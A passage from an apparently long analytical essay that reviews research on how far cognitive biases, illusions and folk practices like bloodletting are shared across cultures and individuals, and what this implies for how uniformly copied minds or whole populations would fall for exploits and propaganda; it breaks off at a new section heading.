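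Neighbouring cultures borrow from each other, so a count like this can make one invention look like many. The researchers therefore also looked at a standard sample with one culture from each of 60 regions, and found bloodletting in 15 of them. Healers used it in different ways and for different illnesses, which would be surprising if it had spread because it cured a particular illness. The prestige of Western doctors could not explain why so many unrelated cultures practised it either.

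Some details did recur. In 11 of the 14 cultures with information on where healers cut, they at least sometimes cut where it hurt, such as the forehead for a headache. In 10 of the 14 cultures with detailed descriptions, people spoke of removing bad blood. European doctors were unusual in more often drawing blood from a different part of the body than the one that hurt.

Miton and colleagues then ran three experiments in the United States, where bloodletting is no longer an ordinary treatment. They used transmission chains, in which each person reads the previous person's version of a story and retells it. Stories about bloodletting survived longer than stories about some other common therapies. When the healer in a story made the cut somewhere other than the painful spot, participants tended to move it towards that spot in their retellings. Changes in the other direction were much rarer.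 The stories thus drifted towards the version most common worldwide, although Americans are probably more familiar with the European one. In the third experiment, a story about an accidental cut could turn into a story about bloodletting.

This is good evidence that the idea suits human minds, but the experiments measured what people remember and pass on, not what they believe or would let a doctor do to them. Common experience might also explain some of what the researchers attribute to a shared mental design. People everywhere have seen a swelling go down after someone drained it, and might reasonably but wrongly assume that draining would also help a headache.

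Anthropologists recorded bloodletting in 15 of the 60 cultures. They may have missed some cases, so this is a minimum, but on this evidence not every society adopted the practice, despite its appeal. Where people did adopt it, it required healers and willing patients, not universal belief. Bloodletting is therefore evidence that people in many places lean towards the same mistake, but not that nearly everyone makes it.

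Divination, oaths and ordeals also have similar features in many cultures. *Truth-making institutions* explains them by two sets of evolved abilities, one for judging whether to trust what others say and one for recruiting allies.

In *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions*, Saral, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether appeal alone can keep a useless practice going. They asked 480 people from six English-speaking countries to feed nine plants on a screen with blue, yellow or red nutrients, which cost 2, 6 and 10 units. Scores depended only on how many plants were fed, the total cost, and luck, so the best solution was to give each plant one blue nutrient. The participants worked in chains of four generations of three people. After six attempts, each person wrote advice for the next generation, whose members could see the scores and choose whom to learn from.

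The average score rose by about 17 points per generation in the half of the chains where the plants were grey, but did not clearly improve in the half where they were coloured. With coloured plants, the most popular approach was to match the colours, giving red to the red plant and a mixture of blue and red to the purple ones. This used about five times as many points as the best solution. The output of a fully fed field could vary by chance between 540 and 900 points, so a waste of 70 or 80 points was easy to miss.

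People in the coloured chains chose the highest scorer to copy 78% of the time, but the people they could choose from had tried much the same things. Only 52% of the solutions in those chains were unique, compared with 78% in the grey ones, so there were fewer good alternatives to find. Shared bias thus reduces the variety of attempts that might have exposed the mistake, an effect that averages don't capture. Still, the most common exact solution accounted for only 16% of those that participants passed on, so the bias did not make everyone behave identically.

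Hong's *When Rituals Fail* (2025) offers a different account of why ineffective practices last. When a ritual fails, people blame something other than the ritual. The Azande of central Africa, for example, put an oracle's mistakes down to stale poison, a broken taboo or witchcraft. Hong argues that each failure still weakens belief a little, but that the doubts don't accumulate across a society because people forget failures or don't report them, and they take everyone else's public conformity as a sign of real confidence.

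This explains how a practice survives better than why unconnected cultures keep inventing the same one, so both it and the account based on appeal can be true. It also suggests that a society can look more uniform than it is, because some people who take part in the ritual may privately doubt it.

Hong adds that traditional societies lack the record-keeping and critical debate that would let evidence of failure accumulate. In the 1830s the French physician Pierre Louis kept such records for pneumonia patients and found that bleeding them did little good. Many doctors were unwilling to give up a familiar treatment on the basis of someone else's figures, and a medical textbook still recommended bloodletting for pneumonia in 1942, according to National Geographic.

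## How far biases differ between cultures

The argument from shared genes does not cover learning, much of which depends on where people grow up. If upbringing changed people's biases enough, a trick that worked on one society would fail on the next, and humanity would have some protection even if everyone within each society thought alike. Psychologists have looked for such differences by giving the same tests to people in dozens of countries. Most of the biases appeared in nearly every country, though their strength varied. But the people who took the tests were more alike than the range of countries suggests.

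### Biases that turn up everywhere

In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky published prospect theory, an account of how people choose between gambles. As part of their evidence, they asked people to choose first between a certain 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000, and then between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. The second choice is the first with both probabilities divided by four. Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, a person should prefer the 3,000 both times or the 4,000 both times. Most people took the certain 3,000 and then switched to the 4,000, apparently because certainty itself appealed to them.

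Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, asked 4,098 people in 19 countries 17 of the original questions. The questions formed 13 contrasts like the one above, and 12 of them matched the 1979 results when the researchers pooled the countries. In individual countries, between 77% and 100% of the contrasts replicated. Australia, mainland China and Hong Kong all reached 100%, so the theory did not work better in the West.

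The strength of the effects varied between countries by more than chance would explain. People within each country also disagreed. Only 47% of the pairs of answers fitted prospect theory but not expected utility theory, while 44% were consistent with expected utility theory and 9% fitted neither. So a bias can appear in 19 countries even when about half of the answers show no sign of it.

The same is true of temporal discounting, the tendency to prefer money now to more money later. Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, gave 13,629 people in 61 countries a series of choices scaled to local incomes. Americans, for instance, first chose between $500 now and $550 in a year. The researchers also looked for five kinds of inconsistency, such as being impatient to receive $500 but not eager to delay paying it. All five occurred in every country,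 and the share of people affected ranged from 11% for the least common to 40% for the most common.

Each person also received a score from 0 (always patient) to 19 (always impatient). National averages ran from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina. Even so, differences between countries accounted for at most 20% of the variance in scores, and for only 2 to 8% of the variance in the inconsistencies. If someone picked all the originals for a population of copies from a single country, the population would lose at most about a fifth of humanity's variance in this trait. If they picked only one original, it would lose all of it, apart from momentary noise and whatever differences the copies later developed. (Some of the variance within countries is itself noise, because people who answer carelessly add to it.)

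A fifth of the variance can still mean large differences between countries at the extremes. Suppose a swindler's offer of quick cash works on everyone with a score above 10.3, the average across countries. If scores follow a bell curve, the offer would work on about 90% of Argentines and 21% of Japanese people.

Part of that gap probably has little to do with how people think. When prices rise quickly, money is worth less next year, and Ruggeri and colleagues found much steeper discounting where inflation was extreme. A Japanese family that moved to Buenos Aires might soon want its money early too. A copied mind might do the same, so variety that comes from people's circumstances could survive copying.

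Biases that people acquire through trial and error may be more uniform. In *Outcome context-dependence is not WEIRD*, Anlló, Bavard and colleagues (2023) had 561 people in 11 countries, including Iran, India, Morocco and Japan, learn which symbols paid best. In one pair, the better symbol paid 1 point 75% of the time and the worse one paid 1 point 25% of the time. A second pair had the same odds but paid 10 points. The researchers then asked people to choose between the better symbol of the first pair, worth 0.75 points on average, and the worse symbol of the second, worth 2.5.

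People chose the more valuable symbol only 33% of the time, and the rate was below half in every country. They seemed to have learnt which symbol in each pair was better, but not how much each was worth. When the same people saw the odds written out, they chose correctly about 60% of the time, and the rate differed between countries. Anlló and colleagues conclude that the learning bias is a fixed feature of human cognition, whereas culture affects how people treat odds described to them. With about 50 people per country, the study could have missed modest differences in learning. But the contrast between the two tasks is what one would expect if culture mostly affects more deliberate reasoning.

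### The same number of biases, but different ones

Most exploits depend on a particular bias, so it matters which biases people in a country have, as well as how many. Ruggeri, Ashcroft-Jones and colleagues (2023), in *The persistence of cognitive biases in financial decisions across economic groups*, tested 4,958 people in 27 countries for ten biases. They asked whether people who escape a poor childhood are less biased than people who stay poor, and found no difference.

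The share of people who showed a bias ranged from 28.2% for temporal discounting to 70% for the ambiguity effect, which is a preference for known odds over unknown ones. People showed an average of 3.23 of the ten biases, and having one did little to predict whether the same person had another. The measurements are rough, since the survey had only 15 questions for the ten biases, but they don't support the idea that nearly everyone has nearly every bias.

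The researchers found no significant differences between countries in models that pooled the biases. The results look quite different in their separate analyses of each bias, which cover 1,458 people who grew up poor, across 25 countries. The table converts some of the estimates into the percentage of low-income people who showed each bias.

| Bias | United States | Lowest country | Highest country |
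|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity effect | 67% | 51% (Serbia) | 89% (South Korea) |
| Temporal discounting | 27% | 10% (Germany) | 66% (Turkey) |
| Framing effect (choosing differently when the same outcome is described as a gain or a loss) | 57% | 30% (Germany) | 68% (South Korea) |
| Loss aversion (giving more weight to a loss than to an equal gain) | 64% | 4% (Greece) | 75% (Czech Republic) |

The highest and lowest of 25 small samples tend to exaggerate the real differences, and none of the samples named here, apart from the American one, had more than 86 people. The Greek figure for loss aversion may well come from a fault in the survey, because the next lowest country, Serbia, had 35%. But chance is unlikely to explain all the differences. Of the 192 comparisons between the United States and 24 other countries on eight biases, 46 were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce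 about ten. An unusual American sample could account for some of the excess, since every comparison uses the same 132 Americans.

The pooled and separate results can both be right. Turkish participants were much more prone to temporal discounting than Americans but less prone to framing (31% against 57%), and differences like these can cancel out in a total. The separate results matter more for the question of monoculture, because a swindler who relies on framing needs people to have that particular bias, and Turks and Americans differ in it even though they have about the same number of biases overall.

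### Who took the tests

The best-known evidence that culture makes little difference is *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello, O'Donnell and others, 2018), which repeated 28 psychological experiments with 15,305 people in 36 countries. The results depended more on which effect was tested than on where it was tested. Only three of the 28 effects differed significantly between more and less WEIRD countries. One of the three concerned what people associate with living in the north or south of a city, which presumably depends on local geography.

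The label WEIRD comes from *The Weirdest People in the World?* (2010), in which Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan argued that psychologists had been generalizing about humanity from an unusual minority. They cited an estimate that 96% of participants in studies published in leading psychology journals came from Western industrialized countries, which have 12% of the world's population. They also reviewed evidence that people in these countries are often outliers, for example in how they share money with strangers and how they reason. In their view, psychologists can't tell whether a finding is universal without testing it on very different people.

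All three co-wrote a critique of Many Labs 2, *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* (Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues, 2024). It points out that 39% of the participants were in the United States, and that every participant came through a university or an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The division into WEIRD and less WEIRD countries was also crude, since it put Chile with Germany and Sweden but not with Uruguay, and counted the United Arab Emirates as not rich.

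The critics measured how much the countries differed using a scale of cultural distance based on surveys of values and beliefs. Some countries are about 0.3 from the United States on this scale, and Germany is 0.069 away. Participants in Many Labs 2 were, on average, in countries only 0.062 away, slightly closer than Germany.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues then ran simulations to find out what differences such a sample could detect. They took an effect of typical size in the United States and made it shrink with cultural distance until it vanished in the most distant countries. Depending on the statistical test, they detected this difference only 6 to 44% of the time. When the effect only halved in the most distant countries, they detected the difference at most 10% of the time.

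The critics have a stake in the answer, but they use simulations to make a strong case that Many Labs 2 could easily have missed large cultural differences. This does not show that the differences exist. When the critics reanalysed the data using cultural distance instead of the crude division, the conclusions hardly changed. About half of the 28 effects also failed to appear at all, and an effect that does not exist cannot vary between cultures. Many Labs 2 is therefore weak evidence in either direction.

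The same worry applies to the other studies. Two thirds of the participants in the prospect theory study had been to university, and nearly four fifths of those in the study of ten biases had completed higher education. More than 700 million adults have never been to school. These studies mostly show that educated internet users in many countries have similar biases. That is a narrower finding, but an online exploit would reach these people first, and an employer choosing whom to copy would probably choose from among them too.

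Studies of people outside this group are usually small, but some of their results are striking. *Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect* (Apicella, Azevedo and colleagues, 2014) tested whether the Hadza, a hunter-gatherer people in Tanzania, show the endowment effect, the tendency to value something more once one owns it. The researchers gave each person one of two nearly equivalent items at random, such as two packets of biscuits or two cigarette lighters, and offered to exchange it for the other. Without an endowment effect, about half should accept, because about half should have received the item they liked less. Hadza in remote camps did swap about half of the time, but those who lived closer to markets and tourists swapped only about a quarter of the time.

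The two groups belong to the same people, so a genetic difference is an unlikely explanation. But families were not randomly assigned to camps, so something other than markets might explain the result. If the result holds up, it is a rare case of a whole community without a standard bias. Free trials, which rely on customers not wanting to give a product back, might work poorly in the remote camps. But there are only about a thousand Hadza, so they add little to the variation in this bias across humanity.

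### Two illusions

Errors are easier to identify in visual illusions than in tests of judgement, because anyone can check the answer with a ruler. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines have the same length, but one ends in ordinary arrowheads and the other in arrowheads that point inwards. Most people see the second line as longer. In the 1960s the psychologist Marshall Segall and his colleagues showed the figure to nearly 2,000 people in 16 societies. Americans were highly susceptible, but some groups, such as the San hunter-gatherers of southern Africa, hardly seemed to see the illusion. Segall's team suggested that people acquire it by living among the straight edges and square corners that carpenters make. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan used these results as a leading example of how deeply culture affects the mind.

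*Is visual perception WEIRD?* (Amir and Firestone, 2025) argues that the Müller-Lyer illusion almost certainly isn't caused by growing up around buildings with straight edges and corners. Guppies trained to swim to the longer of two lines for food also chose the line that looks longer to people. In India, nine children who had apparently been blind from birth all saw the illusion within days of cataract surgery. People blind from birth experience it by touch when they run a finger along raised lines. The illusion also occurs when the figures are made of dots, which have no corners.

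The original data have problems too. Segall's team discarded participants whose answers looked confused or biased, in some cases more than half of a sample. With everyone included, the results for the Zulu participants, most of whom lived in round houses, were closer to the Western results. In most of the supposedly uncarpentered societies, people lived in rectangular houses. Sixty years earlier, the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers had found the illusion to be stronger among the forest-dwelling Urali and Sholaga of India than among the English.

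Amir and Firestone make a convincing case that culture does not create the Müller-Lyer illusion, but they leave it more open whether culture changes the illusion's strength. *Beyond Muller-Lyer*, a reply to their paper, reports large differences in how people in British and American cities, a Namibian town and Namibian villages see several other illusions, including the café wall, in which parallel lines appear to slope.

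If Amir and Firestone are right, the Müller-Lyer illusion is about as close as psychology comes to an error that all humans share. Neither upbringing nor knowing about the illusion removes it. The lines still look unequal to someone who has just measured them, but that person trusts the ruler and no longer believes that one is longer. A population of copied minds could use a ruler to correct the error as well as anyone.

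The Coffer illusion is the opposite case. It is a pattern of shaded stripes in which a viewer can see either rectangles, like door panels, or circles. *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion* compares people in the United States and Britain with the Himba, a semi-nomadic people in Namibia. It found that 97% of the American and British participants saw only the rectangles or saw them first, while 96% of the Himba from traditional villages saw only the circles or saw them first.

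The researchers suggest that living among right angles may explain the difference, but establishing that would take more research, according to Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart*. Himba villagers and Londoners also differ in schooling, familiarity with printed pictures and much else. Schooling may matter less than expected, since a large study described in PsyPost's *Carefully controlled study finds visual illusions are not affected by literacy* found that being able to read made no difference to how people saw illusions.

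Whatever the cause, this is the nearest real example of the split world, in which people think alike within each society but differently between societies. Neither way of seeing the pattern is a mistake, but if someone hid a warning in the circles, nearly everyone on a London street would at first miss it, while nearly everyone in a Himba village would notice it. This kind of variety helps humanity only if the villagers can tell the Londoners what they have seen, because the Londoners on their own would be little better off than copies of one Londoner. A population copied entirely from city dwellers would probably lose the villagers' way of seeing, however many originals it had.

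A culture that sees differently may be less prone to some illusions but more prone to others. Linnell and colleagues compared traditional Himba with urban Himba and Westerners on two illusions about how light or dark a surface is. The traditional Himba were more prone to one and less prone to the other, a mixed pattern like that in the Turkish and American samples.

Differences may be more common in what people notice than in basic vision. In a study described in Scientific American, the psychologist Michael Frank and his team found no strong difference between Americans and Chinese people in an illusion about the size of circles. But when participants described a picture they had just seen, the Chinese tended to say more about the background and the Americans more about the main object. A deception that depended on people overlooking the background might therefore work better in the United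 States, although saying less about the background doesn't prove that Americans would notice less of it.

### Whether cultural variety is shrinking

The remote Hadza and the Himba villagers, whose results differed most from the usual ones, live in ways that are becoming rare. If the Hadza near the markets acquired the endowment effect from contact with traders, economic development may be spreading some biases to people who used to lack them. Humanity could then become more of a cognitive monoculture even if no minds are copied.

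Hanson thinks that much of this has already happened. In essays since 2023 on what he calls cultural drift, he contrasts the many thousands of fairly separate peasant cultures of a few centuries ago with what he describes as a global monoculture, whose elites talk to each other constantly and adopt similar norms. He argues that when there were many small cultures, those with harmful habits tended to fail and others replaced them. He fears that a single world culture could drift into a harmful habit with no rival to replace it.

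Language models may also make people write and think more alike. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati et al., 2026) reviews evidence that the models reproduce the dominant styles of writing and reasoning in their training data. When very many people rely on the same few models, their work can become more alike. So far, there is stronger evidence for an effect on what people write with a model's help than on how they think without it.

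*Worldwide Divergence of Values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024), however, found that national values moved further apart between 1981 and 2022, based on surveys from 76 countries. The gap widened most over tolerance and self-expression, especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world, while neighbouring countries became more alike. This is evidence against the idea that the whole world is becoming Western. It is weaker evidence against Hanson's claim about elites, because a country's elite can resemble elites abroad even when national averages differ.

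Values are also a poor guide to biases, since people who disagree about politics or religion can still make the same errors. To find out whether biases are converging, researchers would need to repeat the same tests in the same countries over several decades. The prospect theory study comes closest, because it repeated questions from 1979 and found that 77% of the effects were weaker than the originals. But repeats of famous experiments usually find weaker effects, and the original samples came from only three countries, with at most 141 people answering any one question. The comparison cannot show whether people have become less biased or whether countries have become more alike.

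## How far biases differ between individuals

In the 61-country study of impatience, at least four fifths of the variance in people's scores lay within countries. So how well variety protects humanity depends mainly on how individuals differ. But most famous experiments on bias, such as those on anchoring, show only how far an average moved.

### How a minority can produce a group effect

*Differences in decisions affected by cognitive biases* (Kakinohana and Pilati, 2023) describes an experiment in which George Quattrone and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two economic programmes. Programme J meant 10% unemployment and 12% inflation, and programme K meant 5% unemployment and 17% inflation. 64% of people chose K. When the researchers instead gave the share of people in work (90% under J and 95% under K), most people chose J, and K's share fell to 46%.

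It is tempting to conclude that wording sways people in general. But imagine 100 people who answer both versions. If 46 choose K both times and 36 choose J both times, the other 18 produce the whole effect by switching from K to J. The wording then fails on 82 people out of 100. The same percentages would also appear if 54 people switched from K to J, 36 switched from J to K, and only 10 stuck with their choice. (A politician who controlled the wording would win the vote either way, so holdouts are little protection when a majority decides and opinion is evenly split.)

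Regenwetter and Robinson (2017), in *The construct-behavior gap in behavioral decision research*, warn against reading individual minds off group results. Regenwetter, Robinson and Wang, in *Are you an exception to your favorite decision theory?*, apply the warning to the 1979 results behind prospect theory. Given a 20% chance of winning 4,000 or a 25% chance of winning 3,000, 65% of people took the chance of 4,000. When the same amounts were losses, 58% preferred the 25% chance of losing 3,000. Kahneman and Tversky called this kind of reversal the reflection effect. Yet as few as 23% of people need have reversed, as in this possible group of 100:

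| | Preferred a 25% chance of losing 3,000 | Preferred a 20% chance of losing 4,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred a 20% chance of winning 4,000 | 23 | 42 | 65 |
| Preferred a 25% chance of winning 3,000 | 35 | 0 | 35 |
| Total | 58 | 42 | 100 |

Here 77 people choose the same odds and amount both times. The true share of people who reversed could be anywhere from 23% to 93%. (Regenwetter and colleagues print 77% as the upper limit, but their own method gives 93%.)

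A group can look irrational even when none of its members is. Regenwetter, Robinson and Wang, in *Reply to Commentaries*, imagine three people who rank options A, B and C differently: ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority's preferences form a cycle although each person's are consistent.

The uncertainty grows when a theory combines several tendencies. In prospect theory's "fourfold pattern", people avoid risk when a gain is likely or a loss unlikely, and seek it when a gain is unlikely or a loss likely. If each tendency is present in 78% to 88% of people, as Regenwetter and colleagues assume from figures published in 1992, then anywhere from 33% to 78% of people have all four. The figure is 48% if the tendencies are unrelated. One participant in the 1992 study nearly always avoided risk with gains and took it with losses,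 whatever the odds. An exploit that needed all four tendencies would have failed on that person, and perhaps on most people.

These are limits on what the results allow, not counts of individuals. Tversky and Kahneman did count individuals in one case, and 46% of Stanford students broke independence, the rule in expected utility theory that whatever two options have in common should not affect the choice between them. So about half of the students may have obeyed the rule, though many scholars have since written that "people" break it.

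Hertwig and Pleskac, in *The Construct–Behavior Gap and the Description–Experience Gap*, accept that majority choices can fit prospect theory even if no single person's choices do, but they argue that science can't do without simplification. An average may well be enough to forecast a market or an election, but not to count the people who differ from the majority.

### Measuring one person's bias

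To measure how biased someone is, researchers have to test that person under both of the conditions being compared, such as with and without an anchor. Berthet (2021), in *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, did this for anchoring with 157 French students. The students first estimated quantities such as the number of babies born in France each day. Later they compared each quantity with an anchor, set by computer at 0.2 to 1.8 times their first estimate, and then estimated again.

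On average, the students moved 13% of the way towards the anchor, but individual averages ranged from 0% to 57%. Berthet discarded individual answers that moved away from the anchor or beyond it, about an eighth of the total, so the real spread may be wider. Anchoring seems to pull most people in the same direction, but by very different amounts.

Another of Berthet's tests measured base-rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is. The students read that a study had 996 women and 4 men, and that Dominique, a randomly chosen participant, was finishing an engineering degree and liked cruising with friends to loud music. Berthet scored an answer as biased if it put the chance that Dominique was a man above 0.4%, the base rate. This standard is harsh, because the description fits men better, so a careful person should raise the estimate somewhat. Even so, the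 average student was biased on only about half of the four problems, and individual scores ranged from none to all four.

Some of this spread is noise. A test's reliability is the share of the variance in its scores that reflects consistent differences between people, and psychologists usually want at least 0.70. Berthet's tests had reliabilities of 0.70 for base-rate neglect and 0.68 for anchoring, but only 0.15 for framing. A test of whether people judge an argument by its conclusion instead of its logic had a reliability of −0.15, which means that a student's answers to different questions did not agree at all.

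Measurement noise makes people look more varied than they are. The standard deviation of the anchoring scores was 12 percentage points. If 68% of the variance is real, the standard deviation of the students' actual proneness to anchoring is about 10 points, which is still large compared with the average of 13. For the framing test, the real spread would be only about two fifths of the measured spread.

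Low reliability can also arise because a person's susceptibility to a bias depends on the situation. *The heuristics-and-biases inventory* (Berthet and de Gardelle, 2023) reviewed 108 studies of 41 biases, with 58,808 participants in total. Reported reliabilities were mostly above 0.70, but they ranged from 0.03 to 0.76 for the sunk cost fallacy, which is carrying on with something because one has already spent money or effort on it. The low values may reflect poor questions, or people may have been about equally prone to the fallacy. It is also possible that someone who finishes an unwanted dessert will abandon a failing business, while someone else leaves the dessert but keeps the business going. If so, different people would resist different attempts to exploit the same bias.

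### Whether some people are prone to biases in general

If the same people were prone to every bias, scores on different tests would rise and fall together. Among Berthet's eight tests, no two had a correlation above 0.22, and only six of the 28 correlations were statistically significant. But unreliable tests also make biases look less related than they are:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)

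The framing test had a reliability of 0.15 and the overconfidence test 0.36. Even if proneness to the two biases were perfectly correlated, the formula would give an observed correlation of only 0.23. Berthet found 0.17, which corresponds to a true correlation of 0.73. Taken at face value, that would be strong evidence for a general proneness to bias.

The correlation nearly disappeared when Berthet improved both tests, raising their reliabilities to 0.74 and 0.81, and gave them to 104 other people. It was 0.06, or 0.08 after the same correction. A third test in that study, with a reliability of 0.85, measured outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out. It too was almost unrelated to the others. With about 100 people, the study could have missed a weak link but probably not a strong one.

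The best evidence comes from *We are all Behavioral, More or Less* (2020), in which the economists Stango and Zinman tested 845 members of a nationally representative American panel for 17 biases, twice, about three years apart. Momentary noise in a person's answers should be unrelated between rounds, so the researchers could use the two rounds to correct for it. After this correction, the average correlation between biases was 0.13, or 0.25 between biases that theory groups together, such as different kinds of overconfidence. By comparison, the average correlation between tests of cognitive skill was 0.58.

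The typical participant showed 10 of the 17 biases. Nobody showed all 17, and about 95% showed at least six. The standard deviation was about two biases, roughly what we would expect if each person had an independent 10-in-17 chance of showing each bias. If a single general tendency toward bias determined all 17, far more people would show nearly all of them or hardly any.

Some researchers find a general factor, a single trait that partly explains performance on all the tests. Grimm and Richter (2024) gave 299 people four tests of rational thinking and found evidence for one, alongside more specific factors. Erceg, Galić and Bubić, in *Normative responding on cognitive bias tasks*, found a weak one, which they attribute mostly to numerical skill and willingness to consider opposing evidence.

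The number of factors needed to describe individual differences in bias depends partly on which tests researchers choose. Berthet, Autissier and de Gardelle (2022), in *Individual differences in decision-making*, found that one factor described a standard set of six decision tasks reasonably well, but that two fitted better once they added four tests of bias. Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Decision Biases*, got remarkably different patterns from different versions of the same tests. Stango and Zinman needed eight factors to summarize participants' biases, cognitive skills, personality traits and preferences. In the published version of their study, *We are all behavioral, more or less*, they reduce the biases and preferences alone to four factors. The number is unsettled, but it looks unlikely that a general proneness to bias is as dominant in these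 tests as general intelligence is in tests of ability.

Intelligence doesn't protect people against every bias either. The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West did much of the early work on this question, and Berthet summarizes the result as a moderate correlation between cognitive ability and performance on tests of bias. Stango and Zinman found an average correlation of −0.25 between cognitive skills and biases, so skill accounts for about 6% of the differences between people on a typical bias. People with better skills were more prone to loss aversion and to avoiding unknown odds. The number of biases also varied more among the most educated people than between the most and the least educated. An employer who copied only very able people would therefore get minds with fewer biases on average, but those minds could still have any particular bias.

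Timothy Bates, a psychologist at the University of Edinburgh, reached a very different conclusion from a study of 1,570 twins. According to Dolan (2025), in *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots*, Bates found that cognitive ability explained nearly all of the irrationality in the study. But the only measure of rationality was the Cognitive Reflection Test, a few problems with a tempting wrong answer. One asks for the price of a ball if a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. (The answer is 5 cents, not 10.)

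Avoiding that mistake takes arithmetic as well as checking the answer. In the American data, too, low cognitive skills went together with mathematical errors and overconfidence, while most other biases formed separate groups. Bates may well be right about errors that a quick calculation exposes, but clever people could still differ from each other as much as anyone on many other biases, such as impatience or a preference for certainty.

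### Different holdouts for different exploits

Suppose that each of ten exploits works on 70% of people. If susceptibility to one is unrelated to susceptibility to another, only about 3% of people fall for all ten (0.7¹⁰), about one in 170,000 resists them all, and everyone else falls for some but not others. If a single trait determines susceptibility to all ten, the same 70% fall for every exploit and the other 30% resist every one. In both cases, each exploit fails on 30% of people.

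It isn't obvious whether a population is safer when the same people resist every bias or when proneness to one bias is unrelated to proneness to another. If the same people always resisted, others could learn to trust them, though swindlers could also learn to avoid them. If proneness is unrelated, someone who saw through the last fraud is no better a guide than anyone else to the next one. But if two weaknesses each affect 70% of people, an exploit that needs both works on only 49% when the weaknesses are unrelated, compared with 70% when the same people have both.

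Real people seem much closer to the unrelated case. With a correlation of 0.13 between resisting one exploit and resisting another, about 39% of the people who resisted the first would resist the second, compared with 30% if the two were unrelated. For related biases, where the correlation is 0.25, about 48% would. A swindler whose tricks all rely on overconfidence would therefore run into the same holdouts more often than one whose tricks vary.

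The difference between the two cases matters much more when people can be copied. If one trait determined who resisted the exploits, an employer could copy someone from the resistant 30%, and every copy would resist all ten. If weaknesses are largely unrelated, almost no one resists all ten. Copies of a typical participant in Stango and Zinman's study would all have the same 10 biases, and even copies of someone from the least biased 5% of the sample would probably share several.

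Adding originals would quickly reduce the number of biases they all share. If every bias had the same 10-in-17 chance of appearing in each person, two originals picked at random would share about six of the 17 biases, five originals about one, and ten probably none. But some biases are much more common than others. If 95% of people had a bias, there would be a 60% chance that all ten originals had it.

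### How much a copy would inherit

Researchers can use twin studies to estimate how much genes contribute to differences in bias between people. Identical twins share nearly all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so if identical twins are more alike in a trait, genes probably explain part of the variation in it. Bates used this method and found that performance on the Cognitive Reflection Test is among the most heritable psychological traits. This is only one test, and it resembles an intelligence test, so other biases may be less heritable.

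But a copy would share more of its original's proneness to a bias than heritability measures, because it has all the original's memories up to the moment of copying. Identical twins grow up as two people, with different teachers, friends and investments. The table uses invented figures to divide the variance in proneness to an imaginary bias into four sources.

| Source of differences between people | Share of variance | Do identical twins share it? | Do two new copies share it? |
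|---|---|---|---|
| Genes | 40% | Yes | Yes |
| Family upbringing | 10% | Yes | Yes |
| Personal experience | 30% | No | Yes |
| Momentary noise | 20% | No | No |
| Resulting correlation | | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Even a bias with no heritability could pass intact to every copy of a person. If someone had learnt from one lucky win to trust their hunches, a billion copies of them would trust their hunches too, though an identical twin might never have learnt to.

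Testing the same person twice is a better guide to how alike copies would be. Berthet and de Gardelle found two studies that report the correlation between the two tests. It was 0.45 and 0.58 for framing (one figure from each study), 0.63 for anchoring and 0.78 for outcome bias. New copies would probably be at least this alike, because people can change between tests and new copies would have had no time to diverge. However, people who remember their first answers may repeat them, which would make these correlations too high. Stango and Zinman treat biases as stable over the three years of their study, so copies' biases might diverge slowly.

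Two copies that live apart would drift from each other faster than either drifts from the original, since both are changing. If people's lasting proneness to a bias correlates at 0.9 with its level ten years earlier, and the copies change independently, their proneness would correlate at about 0.81 after ten years.

Copies that think alike could also behave differently. Hertwig and Pleskac point out that people who learn odds by trying things for themselves see different samples. Suppose an option pays out one time in ten and each person tries it seven times. About 48% of them will never see it pay out, and may act as if it never does. The same would happen to copies who tried it separately, unless they pooled their experience or all learnt from the same source.

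Momentary noise would leave some holdouts too, but mostly temporary ones. Take an exploit that works on half of all people at the first attempt, and suppose that, as the retest figure for anchoring suggests, 63% of the variance in proneness is lasting and the rest is fresh noise each time. If both follow bell curves, these are the shares of each population that would resist:

| Population | Resist one attempt | Resist five attempts in a row |
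|---|---|---|
| Varied humans | 50% | 21% |
| Copies of an average person | 50% | 3% |
| Copies of someone more prone than 84% of people | 10% | Almost none |
| Copies of someone less prone than 84% of people | 90% | 60% |

After a single attempt to exploit a bias, copies of an average person would seem exactly as resistant as humanity. If the attempt were repeated, more and more of the copies would give in, because those that had resisted did so only by chance, while many of the people who had resisted would continue to do so.

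## Propaganda and how alike people respond to it

A propagandist who broadcasts one message to a whole country is relying on something like a cognitive monoculture, in which the same message works on nearly everyone. Past propaganda campaigns and experiments on political advertisements therefore give some idea of how alike people are outside the psychology laboratory.

### Average effect and evenness

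The reach of an exploit such as propaganda is the share of people it works on, and its strength is how far it moves them. Only a wide reach would suggest a monoculture. As with anchoring, the average effect alone doesn't show how wide the reach is, because a small effect on everyone can produce the same average as a large effect on a few people.

Most public argument over propaganda concerns its average effect. Many people believe that the masses are easily led. Straus, in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, quotes Roméo Dallaire, commander of the United Nations force in Rwanda during the 1994 genocide, as saying that radio there was "akin to the voice of God". In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues instead that mass persuasion mostly fails, because people judge what they hear by what they already believe and how much they trust the speaker.

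Neither view settles whether humanity is a monoculture. Stubborn people could all be stubborn in the same way, so that the rare message that persuaded one of them would persuade them all. People could also be gullible in very different ways, with each falling for a different swindler.

### Radio and schools in Nazi Germany

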